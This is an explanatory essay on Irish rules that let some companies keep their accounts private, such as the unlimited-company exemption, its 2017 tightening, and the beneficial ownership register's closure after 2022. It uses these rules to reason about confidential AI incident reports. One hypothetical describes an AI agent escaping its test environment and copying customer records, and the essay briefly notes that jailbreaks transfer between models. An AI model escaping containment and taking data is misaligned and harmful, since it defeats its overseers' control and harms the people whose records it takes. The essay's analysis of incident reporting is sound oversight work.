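# Irish Company Disclosure Exemptions and the Design of Confidential AI Safety Reports

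## What company accounts and AI incident reports are for

Most companies in Ireland must publish accounts every year, but a small number are exempt. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must now report certain safety incidents to authorities in California and the European Union, which mostly keep the reports from the public. Both are disclosure regimes, or sets of rules on who must report what, to whom, by when, and what they may withhold. The Irish regime is decades older, so it offers a record of how companies behave once an exemption exists.

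A 2017 Act removed much of the Irish exemption from publishing company accounts. The data protection law that has closed parts of the Irish company registers protects people, not companies. Later sections give the evidence for both claims.

### Why limited companies publish accounts

When a limited company fails, its creditors can claim only what the company owns. A supplier who delivered €50,000 of goods on credit to a company with €10,000 left in the bank must share that €10,000 with the other creditors, however rich the shareholders are. Lawmakers accept this result because limited liability encourages people to take business risks.

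The *Regulatory Impact Analysis (RIA)* (2017), which Ireland's Department of Jobs, Enterprise and Innovation wrote to explain a change in company law, describes a company's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) as "the only safeguard" it offers to third parties. Suppliers and employees need to know that amount before they decide whether to deal with the company, so it must disclose its financial position publicly each year at the Companies Registration Office (CRO), which keeps Ireland's register of companies. The European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013), which sets accounting rules for the whole bloc, rests on the same argument.

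The argument implies that companies without limited liability have less need to publish accounts. The members of an unlimited company (ULC) are liable for all its debts, so a creditor can pursue them, and EU law does not generally require such a company to publish. The Department counted 4,526 unlimited companies on the Irish register in October 2016, against 197,646 limited ones. It reasons that a supplier can look at the owners' assets instead. This is hard to do because private individuals publish no balance sheets, so the supplier mainly gains the ability to sue the owners.

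According to the directive, accounts also provide a record of past transactions and improve corporate governance. The directive restricts companies to a few standard layouts so that readers can compare companies. Member states may exempt very small companies from general publication if the balance sheet goes to a competent authority and anyone can obtain a copy on application.

### Why AI developers report incidents

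AI incident reporting is not based on an exchange of this kind. A company's creditors chose to deal with it, whereas an AI system can injure people who have never heard of its developer. The developer also usually holds most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. It lists several uses for the information, including preventing repeat incidents, finding new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance.

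The main benefit of incident reports for regulators is learning about dangers early. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that reports can reveal dangers nobody thought to list in advance. A rule that names particular harms can catch only those harms, which is a serious weakness for general-purpose models, because users keep finding new uses for them.

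Other developers have reason to read the reports because models from different companies often share flaws. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which a jailbreak for one language model, an input that gets past its safeguards, also worked on many others. A developer that learns how a rival's safeguard failed can test its own before an attacker does.

The public also has to judge the companies. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), which obliges developers there to report incidents, lists alerting "policymakers and the public" to serious risks as one of its aims. In practice, the public sees very little of the incident reports themselves. Developers reporting under the EU's code of practice file with the AI Office and national authorities (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier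 AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) finds that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The same week, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported one such disclosure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Voluntary publication is useful, but it lets a company choose which events the public will judge it by.

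Collecting incident reports does not by itself make AI safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer links between incident reports and concrete measures to reduce risk, and warns that a growing number of reports could overload regulators.

### Who needs which facts

Nobody has settled what an incident report is supposed to do. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe several possibilities in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A report could contain enough detail to establish the cause of an event, simply flag the event for investigators, or contribute to a search for patterns across many events. Each use requires different information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks for timely notice of actionable information to "the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI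 Risks*, but which information is actionable depends on who receives it.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. During an internal test, an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) gets out of its test environment through a misconfigured network and copies customer records from an outside company.

| Reader | Needs to know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the agent is still running, when the developer noticed, and whether similar tests continue | Very little; it may need the full logs |
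| Other developers | Which network setting let the agent out, so that they can check their own | The name of the outside company |
| Affected people | Which of their records the agent copied, and whether to change their passwords | The method of escape |
| Researchers | How many similar tests ran without an escape, on a measure that all developers share | The customers' identities |
| Public | That the escape happened, who was responsible, and whether the developer has fixed the fault | The logs and the technical method |

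No single document suits all of these readers. A notice to customers to change their passwords is no use to an engineer at another laboratory, and a version written for that engineer could help an attacker while other companies still have the same fault. The obvious response is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same event.

Affected people can also supply information about incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People who never learn of an incident cannot connect it with something odd they noticed.

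### Grounds for secrecy

Some of these facts can do damage if the wrong people read them. Companies and legislators give a few reasons for withholding them, and these reasons differ in how long they apply and which readers they exclude.

Personal privacy is the most familiar reason for confidentiality. An incident log may contain what users typed, including health or financial details. Bommasani and colleagues think privacy is rarely an obstacle to the disclosures they want from developers, but they make an exception for training data and detailed usage data, and incident logs will often fall under that exception. Removing names is only a partial remedy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

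Trade secrets come up in both regimes. The EU accounting directive allows exemptions from certain disclosures that would be "prejudicial" to the company. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues offer a workable test. Facts that competitors already know can be made public with little harm to the company, and sensitive commercial facts can go to the government, provided that it keeps its files secure. Under this test, a trade secret justifies limiting who sees the information but hardly ever justifies withholding it from the regulator.

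Security is a reason to withhold details of flaws that somebody could still exploit. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general descriptions of a risk, but would give the details of a specific vulnerability first to those who can repair it. Once it is repaired, there is less reason to keep those details confidential.

Dangerous technical detail needs separate treatment because it stays dangerous after the model is fixed. Suppose a model gives a user a workable method for making a pathogen more infectious. The developer can stop the model from repeating the answer, but the method would remain dangerous in print, perhaps indefinitely, to people with no connection to the company. SB 53 allows developers to redact published safety documents to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment.

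The candour argument is that people report more, and more honestly, when their reports cannot hurt them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think-tank proposal, starts from developers' reluctance to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure, and suggests safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from liability arising from its reports. GovAI also recommends a trial of safe harbours. The worry about missing reports is reasonable, since Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance even with some mandatory systems, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. But candour is the easiest justification for confidentiality to abuse, because a company can invoke it for any fact it would rather not discuss. Safe harbours also don't require secrecy, since a legislature could protect a company from liability and still publish a version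 of its report.

### Legitimate confidentiality and opacity

A company with a good reason for secrecy may still use it dishonestly, and outsiders can do more about that if they know that something is being kept from them. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if the person kept in the dark knows that it exists, and deep if she does not. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) illustrates the distinction with a manager's closed meeting about an employee's performance. If the employee knows that the meeting took place, she can ask about it or object, even without knowing what anyone said there, but she can do neither if she doesn't know about the meeting at all.

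Pozen, a legal scholar writing about the United States government, treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when. The sort of person can matter more than the number. In Pozen's example, intelligence officials plan to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, might stop the plan while the public still knows nothing about it.

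The theory should be applied to private companies with some care, because they do not owe citizens an account of themselves in the way that a government does. Still, Scheppele developed the distinction for disputes between private parties, and an incident report in a regulator's files is information that the government holds.

Legitimate confidentiality means withholding information from some readers for a stated reason, while someone who can act on the information can read it and check the reason. Opacity means that outsiders cannot tell that something is being withheld, or that nobody who can act on the information sees it. A reader can tell the two apart by asking five questions.

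1. **Is the existence of the withheld matter visible?** A blacked-out paragraph is visible and a missing one is not. Pozen points out that lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests only work for people who already know roughly what to ask for. A public register that lists documents without their contents would be enough to answer yes.
2. **Does the company give a reason?** Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the grounds for secrecy allow.
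3. **Does someone able to act read it?** A report that sits unopened in an agency's inbox fails, and so does one whose only reader has no power to investigate, warn or penalise.
4. **Does anyone check the reason?** Checking requires the original. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text for five years, though keeping a text does not ensure that an official compares it with the published version.
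5. **Does the secrecy end?** The end need not be a date. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict timetable but lists events that may lead to publication, such as the vendor's permission or credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

Confidentiality counts as opacity if the answer to question 1 or question 3 is no. By this strict standard, a report that a diligent regulator reads still fails if no outsider can discover that it exists. Confidentiality is legitimate only if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes. Question 5 is different because some secrets, such as the pathogen method, should perhaps be kept forever, though somebody should at least check from time to time whether the reason for secrecy still holds.

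Many arrangements fall in between. For example, the public may know that a company is withholding information, and a regulator may read that information, without anyone checking the company's reason for withholding it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Accounts fall due every year, so anyone searching the CRO's register can see when a set is missing. AI incidents follow no schedule, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had no incident or failed to report one. This makes question 1 much harder to answer for AI than for accounts.

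Accounts and incident reports also differ in content. Accounts consist largely of figures in a standard layout. Some figures are estimates, as the EU directive acknowledges, but companies make them under common rules. Incident reports are mostly description, and there is no settled threshold for writing one. Sidhu and colleagues show that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, whereas some public databases also count near misses. One accounting principle applies fairly well to incident reports. The directive warns that items too small to matter individually may matter together, and the same is true of near misses.

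Company accounts and AI incident reports differ most in the harm that publishing them can do. A published profit figure may lose a company a customer or help a competitor, while the working details of an AI incident may help someone injure people who had no part in it. Full publication, the normal rule for limited companies, therefore cannot be the normal rule for incident reports. The Irish experience is more useful on the narrower questions of how companies come to qualify for an exemption and whether any official reads what the public cannot.

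## How an Irish company can avoid publishing its accounts

An Irish company can lawfully keep its accounts off the public register if it is an unlimited company (ULC) whose owners are liable for its debts. Until 2017, a ULC could also do this when its owners were not liable, if they held it through certain foreign companies. Limited companies have weaker exemptions, which let some of them publish shortened accounts or file a parent's accounts instead of their own.

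Owners were choosing the unlimited form for privacy well before the law changed. The Irish Times' *Risky double act for firms taking unlimited route* listed the regional airline Aer Arann, the tea company Barry's and the property group Ballymore among the firms that had become unlimited, and warned that conversions were rising sharply.

### The rule in section 1274

Every Irish-registered company must send the CRO an annual return listing its directors, shareholders and share capital. Sections 347 and 348 of the Companies Act 2014 require most companies to attach their accounts. Section 1274 exempts private unlimited companies (ULCs) from that duty, except for "designated ULCs", which must file accounts much as limited companies do. Whether the public can read a ULC's accounts therefore depends mostly on whether it counts as designated.

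The current definition in the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Companies Act 2014* (2014) covers six kinds of company. In this definition, "undertaking" includes partnerships as well as companies.

| Paragraph | Which ULCs must file | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(i) | A subsidiary of a limited undertaking | A US corporation owns an Irish ULC |
| (a)(ii) | A ULC that two or more limited undertakings control between them | Two limited companies own half each, so neither controls it alone |
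| (a)(iii) | A holding company of a limited undertaking | A family's ULC owns a limited company that runs shops |
| (b) | A bank or insurer, or the holding company of one | An unlimited company that sells insurance |
| (c) | A ULC whose members are all limited companies, or are unlimited companies or partnerships with limited companies behind them | A limited partnership owns the ULC, and the only general partner is a limited company |
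| (d) | A ULC whose members, direct or indirect, combine these bodies so that the ultimate owners have limited liability | Several layers of unlimited companies with a limited company at the top |

Limited companies from any country count. Banks and insurers are on the list because of their business, whoever owns them. For the three rules in paragraph (a), the relationship need only have existed for one day during the financial year.

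### How non-filing structures worked

The Irish Statute Book's *Companies Act 2014* (2014) preserves the Act as first passed, which defined a designated ULC more narrowly. Under that definition, an unlimited parent company with only limited companies behind it made its Irish subsidiary a designated ULC only if the law of an EU member state governed the parent. Owners could therefore escape the definition by choosing an unlimited parent from outside the EU.

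The Department of Jobs, Enterprise and Innovation quotes an example from a legal commentary, in which the owners hold an Irish business through two foreign companies:

| Position | Company | Who must pay if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Top | British Virgin Islands limited company | Nobody; its shareholders lose only what they put in |
| Middle | Cayman Islands unlimited company | The British Virgin Islands company |
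| Bottom | Irish unlimited company, which runs the business | The Cayman company |

Suppose the Irish company fails with debts of €5 million and assets of €1 million. Its liquidator can demand the missing €4 million from the Cayman company, which is its only member. The Cayman company owns nothing except its shares in the Irish company, so the claim passes up to the British Virgin Islands company, which owns nothing except its shares in the Cayman company. The people who own the British Virgin Islands company have limited liability, so the claim stops there and the creditors lose €4 million.

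The Irish company did not have to publish accounts either. Under the 2014 definition, a ULC had to file if all its members were limited companies, but this one's only member was an unlimited Cayman Islands company. A ULC also had to file if all its members were unlimited companies with limited companies behind them, but only if those members were governed by the laws of EU countries, which the Cayman company was not. *Non filing structures extinct or on the verge*, a guide from the accountancy body CPA Ireland, adds that a single unlimited member from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) was enough to take a ULC out of the definition.

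A supplier to one of these unlimited companies was in one respect worse off than a supplier to an ordinary limited company, because it had no accounts to read and the word "unlimited" suggested that the owners would pay the company's debts. The Department describes creditors who expected to reach the owners' assets but found them shielded.

EU lawmakers had first tried to address the problem in a 1990 directive, and Ireland followed with regulations in 1993. The regulations left out chains of companies from outside the EU, and the drafters of the 2014 Act kept the omission.

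### The 2017 reform and its opponents

The Companies (Accounting) Act 2017 replaced the definition. In its impact analysis that January, the Department remarked that Ireland had almost the same number of unlimited companies as the United Kingdom, which has far more companies overall. The UK had required unlimited subsidiaries of limited companies to file accounts since at least 1989. These figures are what one would expect if many Irish owners chose the form to avoid filing, though they do not prove it.

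The chairman of the Revenue Commissioners, Ireland's tax authority, wrote to the Department in December 2016 to support the change. The chairman called the structures "artificial arrangements" and said they had made it harder for Ireland to meet its commitments to exchange information with other countries. Foreign tax authorities could not understand why some large Irish companies published accounts while others in the same position did not. The Office of the Director of Corporate Enforcement, which then enforced company law, also supported a tighter exemption.

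A few companies, mostly small and medium-sized, lobbied to keep some of the structures. They argued that if their profit margins were public, larger rivals would undercut them or try to buy them against their will, new competitors might enter the market, suppliers might raise prices, and staff might ask for higher wages. Some owners feared for their personal safety if strangers could see how strong the company's balance sheet was. The companies also complained that other EU countries enforced their filing rules less strictly and that American rivals had an advantage.

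The Department did not deny that publication could hurt these companies, but said an exemption would shelter them from competitors who already had to publish, including other small Irish companies. Nobody, it argued, had shown a market failure to justify this. It said companies that needed help to grow could use grants and research tax credits, which distort competition less, and that weak enforcement elsewhere did not justify a less strict law in Ireland.

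These replies are persuasive on competition, because every limited company faces the same disadvantage. The reply on safety is weaker. The Department pointed to a provision that can keep an officer's home address private where there is evidence of a threat, but that provision doesn't stop a stranger from learning that the owner is rich. The Department also expected a register of beneficial owners to make similar information public anyway.

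The Department considered the extra cost of attaching accounts to a return negligible, because ULCs already had to prepare them in the same form as limited companies. An owner who found publishing accounts too damaging could still avoid it by giving up limited liability.

### Why the definition is so broad

The EU accounting directive requires accounts from an unlimited company only when *all* its members, direct or indirect, have limited liability. The Department rejected copying that wording into Irish law because one individual with a small shareholding would then exempt the whole company, even if limited companies owned nearly all of it and the individual had no money to pay the company's debts. Paragraph (a)(i) covers such a company because it is still a subsidiary of a limited one.

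The companies that lobbied also wanted to replace "at any time during the relevant financial year" with "at the end of the relevant financial year". They thought it unfair that an unlimited group had to publish because it had owned a limited company for one day, for example after buying one and immediately converting it into an unlimited company. The Department answered that a test on a single date would be easy to cheat, because a holding company could transfer its limited subsidiaries to somebody else just before the year ended and take them back just afterwards. The Department kept the existing wording, which is almost identical to a phrase in the UK Companies Act 2006, and accepted that some companies would have to file because they had briefly owned a limited company.

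Paragraph (d), on combinations of companies, drew a different objection, which was that phrases such as "enjoy the protection of limited liability" were new and undefined. The Department thought they were clear enough. It warned that without the paragraph, owners could mix different types of company in one chain and make paragraph (c) "virtually worthless".

The longest argument was about holding companies. Some families owned an unlimited holding company directly, with no foreign company in between, and ran the business through limited subsidiaries. They argued that they had accepted liability for the holding company and that each subsidiary already filed its own accounts. Many also had subsidiaries in countries that do not allow unlimited companies, so they could not simply make every subsidiary unlimited.

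The Department considered separate accounts a poor substitute for group accounts. One subsidiary may employ all the staff while another owns most of the property, so neither set of accounts describes the whole business. The Department also doubted that the families' liability mattered much, because the limited subsidiaries signed the contracts and the holding company had few debts for the families to pay.

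The Department won the argument, but the final Act gave the families more time. The Department's analysis had proposed applying all the changes to financial years beginning in 2017, but the Act postponed the rule for holding companies to years beginning on or after 1 January 2022. The analysis predates that decision, and the minister's answer to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, in February 2021 repeats the date without explaining it. The most likely explanation is that holding companies needed time to reorganise. Everyone who lobbied had complained about timing, and it was the only complaint from a group representing foreign investors. Five years is still generous, and McCann FitzGerald's *Filing of Financial Statements by Private Unlimited Companies (“ULC”)*, a law firm's briefing, pointed out that a company might gain a little more time by changing the date on which its financial year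 began.

### The Cayman structure under the present law

The Irish company in the example above is now a designated ULC on several grounds, so it must file its accounts. Paragraph (a)(i) applies because company law treats a subsidiary's subsidiary as the parent's subsidiary too, which makes the Irish company a subsidiary of the British Virgin Islands company. Paragraph (c) also applies because the Irish company's only member is an unlimited company whose own member is a limited one, and it no longer matters that both are foreign. If the owners added more unlimited companies to the chain, paragraph (d) would cover them.

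The owners might try closing the Irish company and having the Cayman company run the business directly through an Irish branch. The Department had warned that a reform confined to Irish companies would encourage owners to do this, and the 2017 Act extended the branch rules to foreign unlimited companies that would be designated ULCs if they were Irish. The Companies Registration Office counted 3,701 foreign companies with Irish branches at the end of 2025, including 456 from the Cayman Islands.

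Advisers have kept looking for ways around the definition. McCann FitzGerald said that "some structures" had been designed to fall outside it, but also that many unlimited companies had started filing since 2017.

### Who is still exempt, and what they file

In the simplest case, private individuals own a stand-alone ULC, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Companies (Accounting) Act 2017* confirms is still exempt. A group can also qualify if every company in it is unlimited and individuals own the top one. A limited company can apparently hold a minority stake in an exempt ULC if an individual is also a member and the limited company does not share control with other limited companies.

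The exemption does not depend on how rich the owners are. A creditor can recover very little from an owner with no savings, but that owner is as liable in law as a millionaire.

An exempt ULC still files an annual return. Section 1277 (also in the Law Reform Commission's text) requires its auditors to write a separate report for the public file, confirming that they audited the accounts and including the opinion they gave to the members. A supplier can learn from the report whether the auditors thought the accounts true and fair, but does not see the figures. A company that has used an audit exemption, available to small and dormant companies, has no auditors' report to attach. The Companies Registration Office calls this filing "Form B1 – no accounts".

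Public unlimited companies, which are rare, must file full accounts. Ordinary partnerships of individuals do not have to file accounts, but partnerships whose general partners are all limited companies do.

Outsiders can tell that an exempt ULC is withholding its accounts because its return has no accounts attached. The company's name also normally includes "unlimited company" or "ULC". A minister could allow a company to leave those words out until the 2017 Act ended that power, though existing permissions remained valid until they expired.

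It is less clear who checks whether a company qualifies for the exemption. The minister told the Oireachtas in 2021 that a ULC cannot apply for one, because the Act alone determines which companies have to file. So in practice a company and its advisers must work out for themselves whether it is a designated ULC. The CRO sees shareholders' names on the annual return, but if a shareholder is a Cayman company, the return does not show who owns it. The CRO also does not receive the accounts that an exempt company keeps private. Revenue deals with these companies as taxpayers, but the law forbids it to comment on any taxpayer's affairs.

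A ULC below an American corporation is a subsidiary of a limited undertaking, so it is a designated ULC and has to file accounts unless it can use another exemption. A June 2026 article about multinationals in The Irish Times (2026) said that some groups use unlimited structures in which there is "often no requirement at all" to file accounts. For multinationals this is largely out of date, and the article itself takes figures from the CRO filings of Apple's and Microsoft's Irish companies. The statement is true of a family's stand-alone ULC, and literally true if that company has an audit exemption.

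Companies still use the unlimited form after the reform. According to the Companies Registration Office (CRO), ULCs made up about 2% of the register at the end of 2025, or more than 5,000 companies even after allowing for rounding. During that year 145 companies re-registered as ULCs, more than changed to any other type. The CRO's totals combine designated and exempt ULCs, so they do not show how many ULCs keep their accounts private. Some companies will have re-registered for other reasons. For example, the Act's limits on paying out money to shareholders do not apply to unlimited companies, and McCann FitzGerald advises groups to consider this before giving up the form.

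### Exemptions that limited companies can use

A limited company can keep its own accounts private if a parent company in the EEA guarantees its debts. The Irish Statute Book gives the conditions in section 357 as originally enacted. Every shareholder must consent, and the parent must give an irrevocable guarantee covering the whole financial year. The parent must also include the subsidiary in its audited group accounts and mention the exemption in a note to them. The subsidiary then files those group accounts, the guarantee and a notice that it is using the exemption with its annual return.

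The guarantee originally covered only the liabilities in the subsidiary's accounts. The current wording, as given on the legal database Better Regulation, extends it to "all commitments entered into by the company". That would include, for instance, a signed contract that does not yet appear on the company's balance sheet.

A minister's answer on the Oireachtas (2022) website traces the exemption back to 1986 and explains that group accounts should present a parent and its subsidiaries as a single economic entity. Creditors lose access to the subsidiary's accounts but gain a claim on the parent and can read the parent's accounts, which is a fair exchange and a better one than the old non-filing structures offered. Employees and journalists who want to know how the Irish business is doing get much less, because its results are combined with those of the rest of the group.

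An Irish holding company can also file the group accounts of a higher parent in the EEA instead of preparing its own, provided those accounts include the Irish company and its subsidiaries, as Better Regulation's *Documents to be annexed to annual returns* sets out.

Pfizer is an example of how much a company can keep private this way. The drug company has been in Ireland since 1969 and employs more than 4,500 people there, but The Irish Times found its Irish business "buried" in the accounts of a Dutch company that manages its European operations. The public first learned in 2026, from an American filing, how much tax Pfizer pays in Ireland. Multinationals probably now keep more information private by merging accounts in this way than by using unlimited liability.

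Small companies have a different exemption. They can file abridged accounts, which include a balance sheet but leave out the profit and loss account. A company counts as small if it meets two of three limits, on turnover, balance sheet total and number of staff, so it can qualify even with a large balance sheet. OpenAI Ireland, a company limited by shares, filed abridged accounts for 2024. The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland* reports that the company became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users in February of that year. Its *Abridged Financial Statements* show that others owed it €127.6 million, that it owed €128.5 million due within a year, and that its net assets were only €441,963. The company records its sales to customers as an agent, on a net basis, which lowers its turnover.

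The abridged accounts still show that retained profit rose by about €405,500 during the year, which would be the company's profit if it paid no dividend. The balance sheet does not show its sales. The auditors had to examine the full accounts and state in writing that the directors were entitled to file the shorter version. Section 1274 requires no equivalent independent check on a ULC's claim to be exempt.

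Anthropic serves European users through Anthropic Ireland, Limited. The "Limited" in the name means it is a limited company, with the ordinary duty to file accounts.

### What happens to companies that do not file

The first penalty for filing late is a fee that grows by €3 a day, up to €1,200 for each return, according to legalguide.ie's *Annual Return*. In 2025, 15,163 companies paid late fees, with an average of €572.54. That amount may hurt a small shop, but it would hardly matter to a company with something to hide.

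Losing the audit exemption can cost a small company more, because it then has to pay for an audit. Since July 2025, a company that files late more than once in five years loses the exemption for the next two years. Larger companies need an audit anyway, so this penalty doesn't affect them.

A company can also ask a court for more time. If it then files by the new deadline, it pays no late fee and keeps its audit exemption. The Companies Registration Office reports that the District Court and High Court granted 1,313 extension orders in 2025 and refused none. Two companies had obtained second extensions for the same return before the High Court ruled in January 2025 that the Act allows only one.

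A holding company that breaks the new filing rules can be prosecuted and fined up to €5,000, as can each officer at fault, according to the Law Society of Ireland. The CRO started no prosecutions for missing annual returns in 2025, although the Registrar planned some for late 2026.

The most serious sanction is striking a company off the register, which dissolves it. The CRO had suspended this for companies that failed to file returns and resumed the process only in August 2025, starting with 958 companies. By mid-August 2026 it had struck off 2,987 companies for failing to file annual returns, under 1% of the 340,693 Irish companies on the register at the end of 2025. The Irish Times' *Almost 3,000 Irish entities struck off in 2026* (2026) attributes the 2,987 figure to the department responsible for the CRO and links the campaign to a backlog from the Covid pandemic.

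Those companies were struck off for sending no return. A designated ULC that wrongly sends in "Form B1 – no accounts" has sent a return, so a search for missing returns would not find it. To catch the error, somebody would have to compare the form with the company's ownership, including any owners abroad. The Department concluded in its 2017 impact analysis that the reform needed no additional enforcement, because failing to attach accounts was already an offence.

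## How data protection law narrowed Irish company registers

Data protection law cannot keep a company's profits secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people ("natural persons"), not companies. Officials can use the law to withhold who owns a company or where its directors live, but not what the company sells, owes or earns. To withhold a company's tax or survey figures, Irish officials rely on separate laws on taxpayer and statistical secrecy.

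The line between company and personal information is less clear when a company has only one shareholder, because its accounts reveal much about that person's wealth. Even so, limited companies must publish accounts. Data protection law has instead closed most of the register of companies' ultimate owners to the public and raised doubts about a rule requiring directors' home addresses to be published.

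### What the EU court decided in 2022

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, usually someone with at least a quarter of the shares or votes. A 2015 EU directive required member states to record these owners in central registers and open the registers to anyone with a "legitimate interest", a term it did not define. In 2018 EU legislators dropped that condition and opened the registers to everyone. *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes their reasons: scrutiny by the press and civil society would help investigations, and transparency could deter criminals.

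There is some evidence that they were right. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how the anti-corruption organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to discover that the Czech prime minister had been the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. The branch did not need an official's permission to search the register, which is an advantage when investigating a head of government.

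The challenge to public access came from Luxembourg, where two companies asked the registry to hide their owners' details. Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, sets out their arguments. A property company said that its owner, known in the case as WM, often travelled for work to unstable countries with high crime, and that publicity would expose WM's family to kidnapping and blackmail. The other company, Sovim, argued that showing its owner's identity to the general public breached the owner's rights to privacy and data protection, without claiming any particular danger. The registry refused both requests, and a Luxembourg court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

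The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, thought public access interfered only moderately with owners' rights, because the registers held little data and none of it was very sensitive. The Advocate General would have kept public access but required readers to register, so that an owner could, if necessary, find out who had looked.

On 22 November 2022 the judges went further and struck down the public's right of access. They called the interference serious because anyone could use the data to profile a named person, including the person's wealth and the countries, industries and companies they had invested in. It made no difference that the information concerned business. People might look up the data for reasons unrelated to crime, and they could keep and share copies, so an owner had almost no defence against misuse.

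The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022), a press release on the case, explains that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even a serious interference with owners' rights, and that public access helps to achieve this aim. But the judges did not accept that everybody needed access. The 2015 rules had already given it to the authorities, banks and anyone with a legitimate interest. Opening the registers to the whole public harmed owners' rights considerably more, and the judges found that the extra benefit did not make up for this. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges did not accept this as a reason to drop the requirement. They also found that the directive did not define closely enough which data states could publish, and that its optional safeguards,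 such as exemptions for owners in danger, were insufficient.

Transparency International EU considers the fear of kidnapping overstated because the registers list neither an owner's net worth nor a company's assets. But someone who learns from a register that a person owns 60% of a limited company can look up the company's accounts and make a fair guess at what the holding is worth.

A better objection concerns the comparison with the 2015 rules, in which the judges assumed that people with a good reason to look would still be able to. They said that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have such a reason. Under the 2015 directive, however, each country had interpreted "legitimate interest" for itself, in some cases arbitrarily. If nobody passes a country's test, public access has a much larger benefit than the judges supposed.

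### How the Irish register closed

Ireland's Central Register of Beneficial Ownership (RBO) opened in July 2019. Companies must give it each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and stake. The public could see the name, the month and year of birth, the nationality, the country of residence and the stake, but never the home address.

The RBO is most useful when a company's shareholder is another company. In the Cayman structure described earlier, it should name the people who own or control the British Virgin Islands company at the top. The annual return does not name them.

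On 28 November 2022, six days after the judgment, the RBO suspended access for the public and for "designated persons" (the banks, accountants, lawyers and other businesses that must check their customers for money laundering). Designated persons regained access on 22 December, and the police and other authorities kept theirs throughout. According to Transparency International EU, at least eight other countries suspended public access at once, while fourteen formally kept it, although fees and identity checks often made those registers hard to use.

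| Reader | Until 28 November 2022 | June 2023 to 9 November 2026 | From 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, tax and other authorities | Everything, including home addresses | The same | The same, with EU bodies such as Europol added |
| Banks and others who must check customers | Names and stakes, no home addresses | The same | The same |
| Journalists and campaigners | Names and stakes | Names and stakes, but only for companies linked to a conviction or a high-risk country | Names and stakes, with a certificate |
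| Everyone else | Names and stakes | The number of owners on file | The number of owners on file, unless they qualify for a certificate |

In 2017, the Department of Jobs, Enterprise and Innovation argued that this register would give the public much the same information as published accounts. After the closure, it could no longer make that argument.

### The 2023 test

In June 2023 the Minister for Finance let people with a legitimate interest apply to see the register. The RBO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reproduces the conditions. Applicants had to be working to prevent, detect or investigate money laundering or terrorist financing, and had to need the information for that work. They also had to show that the company was connected with someone already convicted of one of those offences, or held assets in a "high risk third country".

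The requirement about the company made the test nearly useless for finding anything new. Suppose a reporter suspects that a politician secretly owns a firm that wins public contracts. The firm's assets are all in Dublin, and nobody has been to court because nobody has established who owns it. The reporter could see the evidence that might lead to a conviction only after someone had been convicted.

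The EU judgment did not require this. *New Irish regulations on access to beneficial ownership information*, a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that Ireland had used the same test in its 2021 rules on trusts and warns that applicants would find the test hard to meet.

In an experiment published in September 2025 as *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, Transparency International applied for access to the registers of 14 EU countries that already had a legitimate-interest system. Sweden gave access instantly to a user with an electronic identity card, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had still not answered a request made in March. Ireland refused by email the same day; the request had not linked the company to a convicted person or a high-risk country.

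Hungary was the only other country to refuse outright, and it took four months to do so. Its officials wanted proof of close links between the applicant and the company, although Hungarian law gives such links only as examples. Irish officials, by contrast, applied their rules as written. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) calls the Irish conditions unique among the countries approached and says they "give the illusion" of access.

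A single organisation's applications are a small sample, but the RBO's figures for 2025 are consistent with the result. It received seven applications based on legitimate interest that year and approved none. Seven is very few for a country with hundreds of thousands of companies. Journalists who had read the conditions probably saw little point in applying.

### Who was still reading

Closing a register to the public does less harm if officials use it well. In 2025 the authorities with full access, including the police, the Revenue Commissioners and the Central Bank, made 480 searches in total, up from 301 in 2024. Banks and other designated persons made 164,815 searches that year.

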